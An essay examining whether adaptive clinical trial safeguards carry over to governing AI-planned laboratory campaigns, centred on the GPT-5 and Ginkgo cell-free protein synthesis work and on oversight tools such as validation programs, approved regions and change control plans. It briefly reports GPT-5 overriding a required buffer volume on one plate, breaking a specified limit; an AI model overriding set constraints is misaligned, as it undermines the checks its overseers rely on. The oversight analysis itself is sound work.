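# Limits of the clinical trial analogy for governing AI-planned experimental campaigns

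## Adaptive trials, AI-planned campaigns and the analogy between them

An adaptive clinical trial tests a medical treatment under a design that can change in response to the results so far, following rules the researchers wrote before the trial began. An AI-planned campaign is a series of experiments in which an AI system, the planner, uses the results so far to choose what to test next. Both use early results to decide how to continue. Medicine has decades of practice at doing this without harming patients or producing false conclusions, while AI-planned campaigns are recent, so adaptive trials are a natural place to look for rules. How many of those rules would also work for AI-planned campaigns depends on what makes each one work in trials.

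### One trial, two doses

Suppose a company has a drug for high blood pressure, and earlier studies have narrowed the daily dose to 10 mg or 20 mg. The company sets up a trial with three arms, or treatments to compare: the lower dose, the higher dose and a placebo as the control. Doctors enrol patients, and a computer assigns each one to an arm at random. Once 100 patients in each arm have finished three months of treatment, a statistician runs an interim analysis, a planned look at the data so far that may lead to stopping or changing the trial. The protocol, which is the trial's written plan, requires keeping the dose with the larger average fall in blood pressure and dropping the other. If that rule eliminates the 10 mg dose, the computer assigns new patients only to 20 mg or placebo. The final analysis compares those two arms, using data from patients enrolled before and after the interim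 analysis.

The company learns from a single trial which dose is better and whether it works, and fewer patients spend months on the weaker dose. But the 20 mg arm may have done better in the interim comparison partly because its first 100 patients happened to do well, and their results remain in the final average. An ordinary analysis, which treats 20 mg as if it had been the only dose from the start, will count some of that luck as drug effect. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), the American drug regulator's edition of a draft international guideline, uses much the same two-dose design as an example. It also states that ignoring another kind of adaptation, a change in the number of patients based on an interim estimate, can more than double the probability of a Type I error, which means concluding that an effect exists when it does not.

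A trial like this one has eight safeguards. Pre-specification means the company fixes the doses, the decision rule and the analysis in writing before it collects any data. Error control means the final test accounts for the interim look and the choice between doses, to keep the chance of a Type I error below an agreed limit. The endpoint, the outcome used to judge success, also stays fixed, so the company may not switch from blood pressure at three months to headaches if the blood pressure results are disappointing. A monitoring committee of independent experts (IDMC or DSMB) sees the interim data with the treatment labels and advises on stopping or changing the trial. Blinding hides those labels from patients and doctors, whose hopes might otherwise affect the care and the measurements. Under stepwise exposure, a few volunteers take small doses before many patients take larger ones. An ethics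 committee reviews the plan and the consent procedure before anyone enrols. The company also registers the trial in a public database at the outset, which makes an unwelcome result harder to hide.

These rules still leave room for judgement. In the FDA text's version of the example, the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for a trial) plans to choose the dose on efficacy alone. The interim data then show that the two doses work about equally well, but the higher one raises an unexpected safety concern. The draft recommends statistical methods that remain valid if the sponsor departs from the planned rule for such a reason. The plan fixes the possible changes to the trial and how the analysis will account for them, but people still decide what to do at the interim look.

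### The scope and status of ICH E20

E20 is a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry develop common standards. It defines an adaptive design narrowly, as one that allows "prospectively planned modifications to one or more aspects of the trial" based on interim analysis of data from the trial's own participants. "Prospectively planned" means that the protocol sets out the possible changes before the trial starts. The guideline therefore doesn't cover a change that a monitoring committee proposes after a surprising interim result. It also doesn't cover a change based entirely on information from outside the trial. E20 focuses on confirmatory trials, which companies run to confirm that a treatment works and to help weigh its benefits and risks, but it describes its principles as relevant to every phase of drug development.

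Within that scope, the draft is cautious. Sponsors should keep adaptations few and simple, and justify the design against alternatives, including trials with no adaptation. Choosing between two doses midway should generally not replace a dose-ranging trial, which tests more doses over a wider range. The broad search comes first, and the adaptive trial addresses the questions that remain. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, reported that companies and European industry groups praised the draft overall but objected to the burden of justification, which they find heavier than for non-adaptive designs.

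ICH endorsed the draft of E20 for public consultation on 25 June 2025, and the FDA announced its availability in the Federal Register (2025) on 30 September. It was still a draft after the ICH Assembly met in Rio de Janeiro in June 2026. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026) lists only one final guideline from that meeting, an annex on good clinical practice. Eglovitch (2026), in *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines*, lists E21, E22 and E23 as the efficacy guidelines making progress, but not E20. The Assembly met again in Prague on 17 and 18 November 2026 and adopted Q1, a guideline on testing the stability of medicines, "among other things", according to the short notice in GMP Publishing's *ICH*. The notice does not mention E20, so it is unclear whether E20 was also adopted, and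 it is safest to treat the June 2025 text as a draft whose details may still change.

### The GPT-5 and Ginkgo campaign

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with a robot-run laboratory in Boston, ran a well-documented AI-planned campaign. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe giving the language model GPT-5 the task of lowering the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins in a mixture of cell contents instead of in living cells. The mixture contains lysate (the contents of broken-open cells, with the debris removed), a DNA template for the desired protein, and many salts, sugars, buffers and nucleotides. These ingredients interact, which makes tuning by hand slow. The endpoint was the cost per gram of superfolder green fluorescent protein (sfGFP), a standard test protein whose glow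 makes it easy to measure.

Each candidate, or option tested in the campaign, was a recipe for the mixture. GPT-5 wrote recipes in batches to fill 384-well plastic plates, with 78 recipes to a plate and four copies of each. A validation program checked that every plate used available reagents, permitted volumes and the required controls. Robots then mixed the recipes and generally left them at 30 °C for 20 hours, and an instrument read the fluorescence. GPT-5 then received the yields, analysed them, wrote notebook entries and proposed the next plates. Ginkgo staff wrote all the robots' protocols, so GPT-5 could choose what went into a plate but could not change how the plate was run.

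The campaign ran for six rounds in six months. Each round was one cycle of proposing, running, measuring and updating. The rounds are numbered 1 to 6 below, although Smith and colleagues number them 0 to 5.

In round 1 GPT-5 had no data or example recipes, so it relied on its training. Its early notebook entries flagged that yields from copies of the same recipe varied by more than 40%. Staff diluted some reagent stocks and reformulated others so that the dispensers could handle them accurately, which brought the typical variation down to 17%. In round 2, using the first results, GPT-5 found cheaper recipes with similar yields. It also requested so many reagents that were not on its list that the team had it rank the requests, then bought what was commercially available and added it to the list for the following rounds. GPT-5 used the new reagents sparingly in round 3, but costs still fell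 and yields rose. After that round staff switched to a different DNA template design and improved their lysate preparation.

The planner's circumstances changed most in round 4, when the team gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access, data-analysis software and much fuller data, including raw fluorescence values and records of dispensing errors. The team also gave it an August 2025 preprint by Olsen and colleagues that described the cheapest recipe then on record. Performance improved sharply. Staff re-tested a varied selection of the best recipes in larger 96-well plates and, by hand, in 2-millilitre tubes, and gave the planner the 96-well results. Round 5 used the same approach and improved cost and yield again. Round 6 raised yields further at about the same cost per litre. The last three rounds took two months.

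| Round | Plates | Candidates | How the team picked among valid designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | Score from a second language model playing a principal investigator |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Same |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Same |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | At random |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | At random |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | Score for GPT-5's reasoning against a rubric by human experts |

It is hard to say how much of the jump in round 4 was due to the planner, because the tools, the preprint, the fuller data, the DNA template and the lysate all changed within one round. Smith and colleagues credit these changes together. They also could not establish whether the second model's scores had picked out better designs, since top recipes came from plates with both high and low scores. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement, *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), that protocol improvements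 and reagent handling required human oversight.

The headline result is a cost of $422 per gram of protein, 40% below $698. The higher figure is the cost of the recipe in the Olsen preprint, calculated from that paper's figures, not the campaign's starting cost. Both figures are for reactions in 2-millilitre tubes rather than the small wells in which GPT-5 searched. The vessel matters because the mixtures make more protein where they get more oxygen. The $422 recipe yielded 3.04 grams per litre in tubes, against 2.39 for the Olsen recipe, but only 0.29 in the 384-well plates, where the Olsen recipe reaches about 0.25. A different recipe, at $430, yielded 0.72 in the plates. All six top recipes listed by Smith and colleagues beat the old record in tubes, at $422 to $470.

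The 40% saving per gram of protein came from a mixture that was roughly a quarter cheaper and a yield that was roughly a quarter higher. At 3.04 grams per litre, $422 per gram works out at about $1,280 per litre of mixture, against $1,676 for the Olsen recipe. Lysate and DNA account for over nine-tenths of the Olsen recipe's cost, and the campaign's standard protocol fixed both at lower levels (25% lysate by volume instead of 30%, and 5 nanomolar DNA instead of about 8.7). A good part of the mixture's lower cost therefore seems to come from settings that people chose. The planner's contribution is clearer in the other reagents, whose cost fell from $60 to $26 per gram of protein, and in the yield, although the better lysate presumably helped there too.

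The published totals are inconsistent. The paper's results text gives 29,527 candidates on 480 plates, but the figures in the table add up to 28,008 candidates on the same number of plates. The discussion section gives over 580 plates and 36,000 candidates, and OpenAI also gives more than 36,000 candidates on 580 plates. The larger count fits the paper's "almost 150,000 datapoints", since 36,000 recipes at four copies each make 144,000. It may include plates outside the six rounds, or plates whose data never went back to GPT-5, but neither the paper nor OpenAI explains the difference. The published figures support only rough totals of 28,000 candidates in the documented rounds and 36,000 overall.

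Smith and colleagues found fundamental flaws in the plans for only two of 480 plates. In one, GPT-5 overrode the required buffer volume to make room for more reagents, which pushed the total above the specified 20 microlitres. Staff then tightened the validation program to catch that error. In the other, a unit conversion error left only glucose and ribose in each well. The recipes generalise less reliably. When the team tried one of the top six recipes on twelve other proteins, six of the proteins appeared on a standard gel and a more sensitive assay detected nine.

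### Greedy and long-horizon planning

Planners differ in how far ahead they look. A greedy planner picks the next experiment with the largest expected immediate gain, whether that is a cheaper recipe or a more precise prediction. A long-horizon planner looks for the best sequence of experiments and runs the first one. It might spend a whole round on recipes that it expects to fail, varying only the acidity, because knowing how acidity affects the results will make the next four rounds more productive. The number of possible sequences grows quickly (ten options per round over six rounds make a million), so practical planners approximate. A supervisor can judge a greedy planner's proposal more or less by itself, but a long-horizon planner's proposal may look pointless, or harmless, until the supervisor sees what it prepares for. GPT-5 behaved somewhat like both. It designed one round at a time,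 but its notebook also listed reagents worth trying later.

### What the analogy is, and how to test it

Some policy proposals would have a regulator license advanced AI models before release, much as the FDA approves drugs. In this better-known comparison between AI and medicine, the model corresponds to the drug. In the comparison with adaptive trials, the model corresponds to the trial's designers, and the drug corresponds to the recipe, molecule or hypothesis under test. The two comparisons raise different problems, which can have different answers. A regulator could license GPT-5 for general use without taking a view on whether a particular laboratory should let it choose the next thousand experiments with a virus, and a model that no regulator has examined could plan a harmless campaign on protein yields.

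There is a good case for using clinical trials as the precedent, because AI-planned campaigns share a statistical problem with them and have similar incentives. Whether a trial picks the better of two doses or a campaign picks the best of 28,000 recipes, the winner owes its place partly to luck, and the data used to select it will overstate how well it performs. The GPT-5 study was written entirely by current or former employees of Ginkgo or OpenAI, the companies that paid for it. This doesn't imply bad faith, since drug sponsors are ordinarily in the same position. Many of the rules and procedures around trials exist so that other people need not take the sponsor's word.

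The most useful feature of adaptive trials is probably that reviewers approve a procedure instead of each decision separately. They agree beforehand which changes are allowed, what evidence is required and who decides, so the trial can change course without repeating the whole review. A committee could not debate each of 28,000 recipes. If this approach also works for a planner that proposes thousands of candidates a month, it would allow oversight of campaigns too large to review one experiment at a time.

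The campaign also differs from a trial in some large ways. People draw up a short list of arms for a trial, whereas GPT-5 wrote its own candidates and, partway through, helped enlarge the set of ingredients it could use. The blood-pressure trial has one interim look, while results redirected the campaign at five points. A trial takes months to produce an outcome for each patient, and the campaign took about a day per plate. The campaign had no human subjects, whereas a trial's subjects consent to take part and can report a headache or withdraw.

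The match with E20 is looser than it first appears. Most of the campaign was search, which in drug development comes before the confirmatory trial, and the part that most resembles confirmation is the re-testing of a few winners in tubes. Several of the most important changes would fall outside E20's definition of an adaptive design, or at least fit it poorly. Staff altered the lysate, the DNA template and the planner's tools between rounds, and the Olsen preprint was information from outside the campaign. Nothing in the published account suggests that the team had written these changes into a protocol before round 1. A sponsor who made such changes in the middle of a confirmatory trial would have to justify them at length, but they were sensible for a laboratory trying to make a cheaper protein mixture.

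Testing the analogy one safeguard at a time is more workable than listing similarities and differences, which won't settle much because critics and enthusiasts can each keep adding to their side. A safeguard transfers if the conditions that make it work in trials also hold in the campaign. Applying this test means identifying what the safeguard does in a trial and which features of trials it relies on, then checking whether the campaign has those features. If one is missing, the safeguard's function may still be needed, and the next step is to look for a modified version that can perform it without that feature.

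Adaptation transfers from clinical trials to AI-planned campaigns. It works only if results arrive before the next commitments, and the FDA text warns that adaptive designs may be a poor choice where participants enrol quickly relative to the time it takes to measure the endpoint. In the blood-pressure trial, if the company fills all its places in six weeks and the endpoint takes three months, every patient is already on a treatment by the time of the interim analysis, and nobody is left to assign to a different one. In the GPT-5 campaign, the reactions took about 20 hours and GPT-5 had one round's data before it designed the next, so the condition was met more comfortably than it is in many trials.

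Dropping the weaker dose transfers less well. It relies on a list of doses, so E20 requires a sponsor who plans to select among treatments to specify every candidate comparison in advance. No such list could have existed for the recipes of round 6 when round 1 began. The rule therefore can't transfer as it stands, and any replacement has to put limits on candidates that nobody has thought of yet.

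The test's results apply to particular campaigns, not to AI planning in general. Making a glowing protein in 20-microlitre drops is among the least hazardous kinds of work in biology, and a safeguard that seems unnecessary there may be essential elsewhere. OpenAI itself notes that a model able to improve laboratory protocols may have implications for biosecurity. If the same planner and robots were used to work with a pathogen, the conditions would need to be checked again.

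## Fixing the plan in advance when the options are not listed

Pre-specification in a clinical trial prevents a sponsor from choosing the analysis that makes the drug look best after seeing the results. It also allows regulators and an ethics committee to judge in advance what may happen to patients. Both are manageable when the list of options is short. Without a list, it is still fairly easy to protect a campaign's conclusions, because somebody can re-test the option that performed best, but it is much harder to judge the experiments before they run.

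### What E20 requires in writing

E20 requires the sponsor to specify, before the first patient enrols, the number and timing of interim analyses, the type of adaptation, the methods for producing interim results, the anticipated rule for the adaptation decision and the method of the final analysis. For the blood-pressure trial, that covers the single interim analysis and the rule for dropping a dose. If the trial could also change its size, the sponsor would specify the formula for calculating the new number of patients from the interim estimate, with a minimum and a maximum. The sponsor also needs a plan for patients taking the dropped dose.

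The sponsor must also define every candidate estimand. An estimand is an exact description of the effect that a trial sets out to estimate. It specifies the patients, the treatment and the alternative it is compared with, the outcome, and how the analysis will handle complications such as patients who stop taking their tablets. The two-dose trial has two candidates, the effects of 10 mg and of 20 mg, each compared with placebo. The interim analysis determines which one the final analysis will estimate, but the sponsor defines both in advance and submits all of this to the regulators before the trial begins.

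E20 gives two main reasons for keeping adaptations few. Each adaptation adds uncertainty about whether the trial will produce interpretable results. A sponsor who replaces a sequence of trials with one heavily adaptive trial also loses the pause between trials, when people can reflect on the results and design the next study properly. The draft therefore tells sponsors who plan several adaptations to discuss whether they should run more exploratory trials first.

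The word "anticipated" allows for departures from the plan, such as rejecting the higher dose over an unexpected safety concern. One way to keep the conclusions valid after a departure is to combine the data with fixed weights. In a trial that may grow after its interim analysis, the statistician can calculate one test statistic from the patients before that point and another from the patients after it, then combine them with weights fixed in the protocol. If the drug does nothing, the later statistic follows the same distribution whatever size the committee chooses for the second stage. The committee can therefore overrule the formula without raising the chance of wrongly concluding that the drug works. E20 similarly favors rules that the committee may ignore when deciding whether to stop for futility, which means ending a trial that looks unlikely to succeed, because such decisions often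 depend on safety data or other outcomes that no formula includes.

This freedom depends on the later data being independent of the information behind the decision. In a trial that measures the time until a stroke, many patients will have had no stroke by the interim analysis, but their other measurements may already help predict who will have one. Using those measurements in the decision can raise the Type I error probability, even with methods designed for adaptive trials. One of E20's remedies is a rule that uses only the primary endpoint and must be followed exactly. A laboratory that makes every mixture fresh has less of this problem, although a shared batch of lysate can still link one round's results to the next.

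Drug companies disagree about how much freedom a trial plan should leave. The European Medicines Agency's *Overview of comments received* (2026) includes comments from EFPIA, the trade federation of Europe's research-based drug companies. In one comment, EFPIA points out that sponsors can hardly simulate departures from the plan made for reasons of benefit and risk, and asks whether they may acknowledge such departures up front and adjust if they occur. In another, it objects that "anticipated" rules make it unclear whether a design is thoroughly pre-specified or just a range of options. It adds that methods that tolerate departures may be so conservative that the trial loses the efficiency that adapting was meant to provide.

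The second comment is reasonable, since a reviewer can predict less from a rule that people may ignore. E20 can allow this looseness because the trial has so few possible next steps. Whether or not the committee follows the rule, the next patients to enrol will get 10 mg, 20 mg or placebo.

### What a short list allows reviewers to do

A reviewer of the blood-pressure trial can read every branch. For the branch that continues with 20 mg, the reviewer checks whether the dose is acceptable for the patients who will take it and whether the final analysis fits. Repeating those checks for 10 mg more or less completes the review of the adaptation. The number of branches grows quickly with the number of decisions. Five interim analyses with three possible decisions at each make 243 paths, which is another reason to limit the number of adaptations.

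Reviewers can also ask about a design's operating characteristics, which are how often it errs or succeeds under assumed truths. Suppose 20 mg lowers blood pressure by 2 mmHg more than 10 mg, and individual results vary with a standard deviation of 10 mmHg. With 100 patients in each arm at the interim analysis, the rule will keep the better dose 92% of the time. If the true difference is only 1 mmHg, the figure falls to 76%. If the difference is 2 mmHg but the company does the interim analysis with only 30 patients per arm, the figure is 78%. A reviewer who sees these figures can argue for a later interim analysis before the trial starts.

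These probabilities come from a one-line calculation. More complicated designs need simulation, in which a computer runs the trial many times under each assumed truth and counts the outcomes. The FDA text suggests that estimating the Type I error probability may take 100,000 or more runs per scenario. For an error rate of 2.5%, that many runs would give an estimate accurate to about a tenth of a percentage point. The sponsor should include a well-understood design as a benchmark and justify the claim that the scenarios cover everything plausible.

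That claim is the weak point because a trial's error rate may depend on nuisance parameters, which are quantities that affect the result but are not being studied, such as how much blood pressure varies between patients. E20 states that even for the simplest designs it is impossible to simulate every combination of them. Sponsors instead simulate a grid of values, then argue that the grid is wide enough and that the error rate stays acceptable between its points. The draft calls for additional justification for designs whose error rate can only be understood this way. The argument can still succeed in a trial because there are few unknowns and earlier trials have usually given some idea of their range.

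### Large spaces and open ones

Suppose a planner may combine 20 reagents, each at five levels. That allows 5^20 possible recipes, or about 95 trillion, which is too many for anyone to read. At the pace of the GPT-5 campaign, which tested some 28,000 in six months, a laboratory would need 1.7 billion years to try them all.

The space of recipes is still defined. A person or a program can tell whether a given recipe belongs to it before the first experiment is run, so reviewers can reason about recipes they will never see. A cap on one reagent's concentration applies to all 95 trillion recipes. The 20 reagents form 190 pairs, or 4,750 combinations once their levels are included, which is few enough to check for known incompatibilities.

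Simulation is possible in a defined space, but it is harder than in a trial because the assumed truth has to be a formula that gives a yield for any recipe, rather than one or two numbers. The people running the simulation have to invent several such formulas and run the planner on each. This takes little computation for a conventional optimisation algorithm but far more for a language model, which would have to design 48 million plates to simulate 100,000 campaigns of 480 plates each. Cruder questions need far fewer runs. A worse problem is that language models are trained on some real chemistry, so their behaviour with invented yields may be a poor guide to their behaviour in the laboratory.

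The difficulty is of a different kind when the planner can propose reagents that are not on the list, as GPT-5 did. Listing a 21st reagent at the outset would only multiply the count by five, but a reagent that nobody has named has no cap, no entry in the table of incompatibilities and no term in the simulation formula. No set of scenarios can cover it, because writing the scenario would mean naming the reagent. A space is open when it allows such reagents, and even a very small campaign can have an open space. A planner that can use any substance in each of ten experiments is harder to review in advance than one that picks 28,000 recipes from a fixed list of reagents.

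Medicine has a partial precedent in the platform trial. Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Statistics*, describe platform trials as organised around a disease instead of particular treatments, with a master protocol under which researchers can evaluate new treatments as they become available. A treatment can therefore join in the third year without having been listed at the start. But people nominate the treatments, usually a few at a time and with earlier evidence about each, so each can be reviewed separately. An AI planner could nominate 50 options in an afternoon, which would make separate review harder. Cinelli and colleagues list adapting pre-analysis plans to experiments automated by AI agents among the field's unsolved problems.

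If reviewers can't approve the options one by one, they have to approve something else.

### Approving a region

One model comes from drug manufacturing. ICH's guideline on pharmaceutical development, Q8, uses the term "design space" for the combinations of ingredients and process settings that a manufacturer has shown to give acceptable quality. Once regulators approve the space, the manufacturer can make changes within it without asking again, but moving outside it normally requires a new approval. For an AI-planned campaign, the equivalent is an approved region, a bounded set of experiments that reviewers assess as a whole.

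A manufacturer gets a design space approved by showing experimentally that it gives good results throughout, whereas a laboratory runs a campaign because nobody knows which recipes will give good results. Reviewers can therefore approve a region of recipes only on the narrower ground that every experiment in it would be acceptable even if it failed. This is easy to establish for salts and sugars in 20-microlitre drops, but with compounds of unknown toxicity, the campaign may be intended to find out which experiments are acceptable.

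The shape of the region also matters. Ingredients interact, so giving each one its own range can allow bad combinations. GPT-5's analysis of its own results suggested that the best amount of buffer depends on what else is in the mixture, which Smith and colleagues consider plausible but in need of further experiments. In that campaign a bad combination meant only a dim well, but where one could do damage, separate ranges aren't enough. Checking every pair helps but can miss interactions among three reagents. There are 1,140 ways to choose three reagents out of 20, with 142,500 combinations of levels, and the literature on three-way interactions is thin for most substances.

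An approved region works well for a large space of options but hardly at all for an open-ended one, because any option not listed falls outside it. Widening the boundary doesn't solve this. A region defined as "any reagent that a supplier will sell us" would have covered everything Ginkgo bought for GPT-5, but it would also cover many poisons, and nobody could claim to have reviewed everything in it.

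### Approving a procedure for change

Another possibility is to approve the procedure for adding new options. American regulation of medical devices has a version of this, the predetermined change control plan. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that the regulator authorises certain future modifications to an AI-enabled device as part of the original marketing application, so the manufacturer can make them later without a new application. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. These rules treat AI as the regulated product rather than the planner of experiments, so only the form of the approval is relevant here.

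A plan has three parts: the planned modifications; the methods for developing, validating and implementing them; and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan for AI-enabled device software*). Suppose a company sells software that looks for fractures in X-rays. Its plan might provide for retraining the software on images from new scanners, set the test that each retrained version must pass, and assess what could go wrong for patients if a version passed when it shouldn't have. Changes that the plan covers need no further application. The FDA's guidance also sets out when a modification triggers a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

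A laboratory could borrow much of this. The plan might allow the planner to request a reagent, but require a chemist to read the safety data, set a maximum concentration and run a test plate before the reagent goes on the list for the next round. Ginkgo's software already imposed part of this procedure, because it stored a stock concentration, chemical composition and unit cost for each available reagent.

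A change control plan still depends on a list. The law firm Knobbe Martens says these plans describe "what modifications will be made" and how the manufacturer will assess them. The company with the fracture software knows that new scanners are coming. A team running an open search can only describe kinds of change, and the description gets less informative as it gets broader. A reviewer can assess "other energy sources for protein synthesis", but "whatever the planner considers useful" leaves the decision entirely to whoever checks the requests, so the reviewers have approved that person's judgement rather than a plan. That may be reasonable when requests arrive a couple of dozen at a time.

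### Checking each proposal by machine

The third substitute is to let proposals vary freely and have a program check each one against written limits. Ginkgo's validation program did this, with limits on reagents, volumes, controls and replicates. Some designs failed the check, so Smith and colleagues had GPT-5 write twice as many as they needed.

A program like this can check every one of 28,000 recipes, which no committee could do, but it establishes only that a design is well formed and that the robots can carry it out. The paper sometimes describes the checks as a filter for scientific validity, which overstates what they do. For one plate, GPT-5 divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting nanolitres to microlitres, which left glucose and ribose as the only reagents. The plate passed the checks, the robots ran it, and it produced no protein.

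A rule that rejects recipes without the building blocks of RNA would be easy to add but wrong for some campaigns, since leaving out an ingredient is a standard way to find out what it does. Whether the plate was foolish depends on its purpose, which can't be determined from the volumes. Like any list, the rules also cover only the errors that somebody has thought of or has already seen, as with the buffer error.

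The count of two flawed plates in 480 includes only flaws that people noticed after execution, in designs that had already passed the checking program. It is weak evidence of how often the planner makes mistakes, and no evidence of how often it proposes something valid but pointless. This hardly matters in a cheap and harmless campaign, where a wasted plate uses up some reagents and a day. The same program would offer very little protection if a wasted plate could hurt someone.

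### Preregistration when another run costs pennies

Besides its role in permission, pre-specification is also meant to keep the conclusions honest, and the social sciences have useful experience with this. Preregistration means publicly committing to hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that researchers should now do this for behavioural experiments in which language models replace human participants.

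The argument rests on how many versions of a study a researcher can try when each takes seconds and costs pennies. The researcher can vary the model, the wording of the prompt, the randomness of the output, the treatment of refusals and the statistical test. To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro simulated a study of anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. Across 2,430 defensible ways of running the study, the results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse. A researcher who reported only one of them could have reached almost any conclusion, including an apparently robust one that held in three different models.

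Vaccaro proposes a template in which researchers record the exact model version, the full text of the prompts, and how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. Without that count, they could explore for weeks and then register the version that worked. Researchers can still adapt the plan if they state the rule for doing so in advance. For example, a team might commit to using harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%.

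Some economists think preregistration is pointless when experiments are cheap. Vaccaro quotes John Horton and colleagues, who wrote that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be." Vaccaro replies that expense used to limit how much searching anyone could do, and that preregistration now has to provide that limit. The reply is persuasive for studies of this kind, because anyone can rerun the published version cheaply, but a rerun doesn't reveal how many other versions were tried first.

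In Vaccaro's paper, people plan the experiments and AI agents are the subjects, so the argument applies only in part to a campaign planned by an AI system. Laboratory work still costs money, mostly for reagents and consumables, which puts some limit on how many experiments the planner can run. Almost nothing limits how many analyses it can try. A planner with a computer can test 100 ways of discarding outliers in a few minutes, so a team that wants its result to be believed should choose one before the data arrive.

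What the team claims also matters. If it claims that a certain recipe makes protein for $422 a gram, other laboratories can test the recipe, however the planner found it. Re-testing the recipe won't settle a claim that GPT-5 is good at finding recipes. That claim depends on how the recipe was found, including which model version, prompts and tools the team used, when people stepped in, and how many other attempts the team made. Vaccaro's template suits this second kind of claim very well, because the planner is the subject of the experiment.

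### Freezing one stage at a time

A team that can't plan a whole campaign can still plan the next part of it. Jain and Vedam (2026) did this in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, which studies whether a coding agent that has not yet solved a software problem should start over. They chose each experiment based on the one before, but fixed its tasks, intervention, outcome and stopping rule before collecting new outcomes.

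In the first stage, restarting one model after 16 calls, instead of letting it run for 30, appeared to raise its success rate by 2.29 percentage points on seven tasks. The second stage kept the 16-call limit fixed and tested it on 12 new tasks. Across all 19 tasks, the success rate fell by an average of 0.21 points, which implies a drop of about 1.7 points on the new tasks alone. Testing the fixed limit on new tasks showed that the early gain was probably luck.

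A later stage tested whether an agent that kept producing invalid output would recover if it lost its conversation history but kept its work. Jain and Vedam had decided in advance to expand this experiment only if success rose by at least five points or the change rescued two attempts, and in either case only if average cost rose by no more than 20%. None of the 20 treated attempts succeeded, compared with one of the 20 untreated attempts, and the cost rose by 57%. Their rule therefore ruled out expanding the experiment.

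They add that freezing the stages doesn't make an adaptive research programme equivalent to one preregistered confirmatory study. A team can keep adding stages until one succeeds, so the error rate of the whole sequence has to be accounted for separately.

Campaigns that run in rounds could adopt the practice easily. Before each round, the team would record the permitted reagents and their limits, the number of plates, the endpoint, the analysis, and the planner's version and tools. The planner could then choose experiments freely within these terms until the round ended. In the GPT-5 campaign, this would have meant writing six short documents in six months, and it would have left a clear record of the many changes made before round 4. If a planner completes a round every few minutes, the team would have to fix the terms for many rounds at a time.

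### Does a fixed plan defeat the purpose of open search?

The natural objection is that people run open searches to find what they did not expect, so a plan written beforehand either rules out the best discoveries or is too vague to be useful. The GPT-5 campaign gives this objection some support, because its largest improvement followed a set of changes that nobody appears to have planned in advance.

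Vaccaro answers that preregistration allows exploration as long as researchers don't present it as a test. A surprising result is more credible if they label it exploratory and then confirm it in a preregistered follow-up than if they claim to have predicted it all along. Drug development already works much like this. For exploratory trials, E20 accepts more adaptations and says the protocol may need only general principles instead of a specific rule, because separate trials will usually confirm the findings. Its example is a trial that raises the dose step by step, in which doctors weigh a statistical model's recommendation against side effects the model leaves out.

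A campaign can follow the same pattern, with a loosely planned search and then a tightly planned confirmatory run. The strict plan for the GPT-5 campaign would have fitted on a page, listing which recipes to re-test, in which vessel, with how many copies, and against what baseline. The published comparison sets new measurements from 20-microlitre reactions against figures that Olsen and colleagues reported for 15-microlitre reactions in their own laboratory. If the baseline had been written down in advance, somebody would probably have suggested mixing the older recipe too and running it alongside the new ones.

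This answers the objection for conclusions, since a confirmatory run can correct a false finding. It doesn't help in deciding which experiments to permit, because a confirmatory run can't undo the harm an experiment does. E20 makes the same distinction. It relaxes the planning rules for exploratory trials but still requires any monitoring plan to protect participants.

Part of the objection therefore stands, because the search has to wait whenever a planner proposes something that reviewers have not considered. In the GPT-5 campaign, this would have added very little delay, since staff had to order the new reagents anyway and somebody could have reviewed them before they arrived. The wait will be more of a nuisance in a laboratory that already has thousands of compounds on the shelf and a robot that can fetch any of them, and staff there will be tempted to approve them all at once.

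## Controlling false findings across many tests and many looks

A campaign can stay within its approved region and still reach false conclusions. In a trial, the fixed plan lets a statistician calculate the chance of a Type I error and set thresholds that limit it, usually to 5%. This calculation is manageable because investigators test only one or two hypotheses and analyze the data a few times, whereas an AI planner may test thousands of hypotheses and analyze the data after every plate.

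### Several looks at one question

Suppose a company compares a drug with placebo at five evenly spaced analyses and will stop and declare success the first time the p-value falls below 0.05. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the drug does nothing.) A drug that does nothing would pass about 14% of the time. This is lower than the 23% for five independent tests because each analysis includes all the earlier patients. With twenty analyses the rate is about 25%, and it approaches 100% as the number of analyses grows without limit.

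In the 1970s statisticians worked out thresholds, called group sequential boundaries, that bring the total chance of a false positive back to 5%. Stuart Pocock's boundary uses the same stricter threshold at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's boundary uses an extremely strict threshold at early looks and an almost unadjusted one at the last.

| Look | Share of patients | No adjustment | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
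|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.041 |
| Overall Type I error | | 14% | 5% | 5% |

A p-value of 0.01 at the first look would end a Pocock trial but not an O'Brien–Fleming trial. A p-value of 0.03 at the last look would count as success only under O'Brien–Fleming. To keep 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the assumed size), a Pocock trial may need up to about 23% more patients than a trial with a single analysis, and an O'Brien–Fleming trial up to about 3% more.

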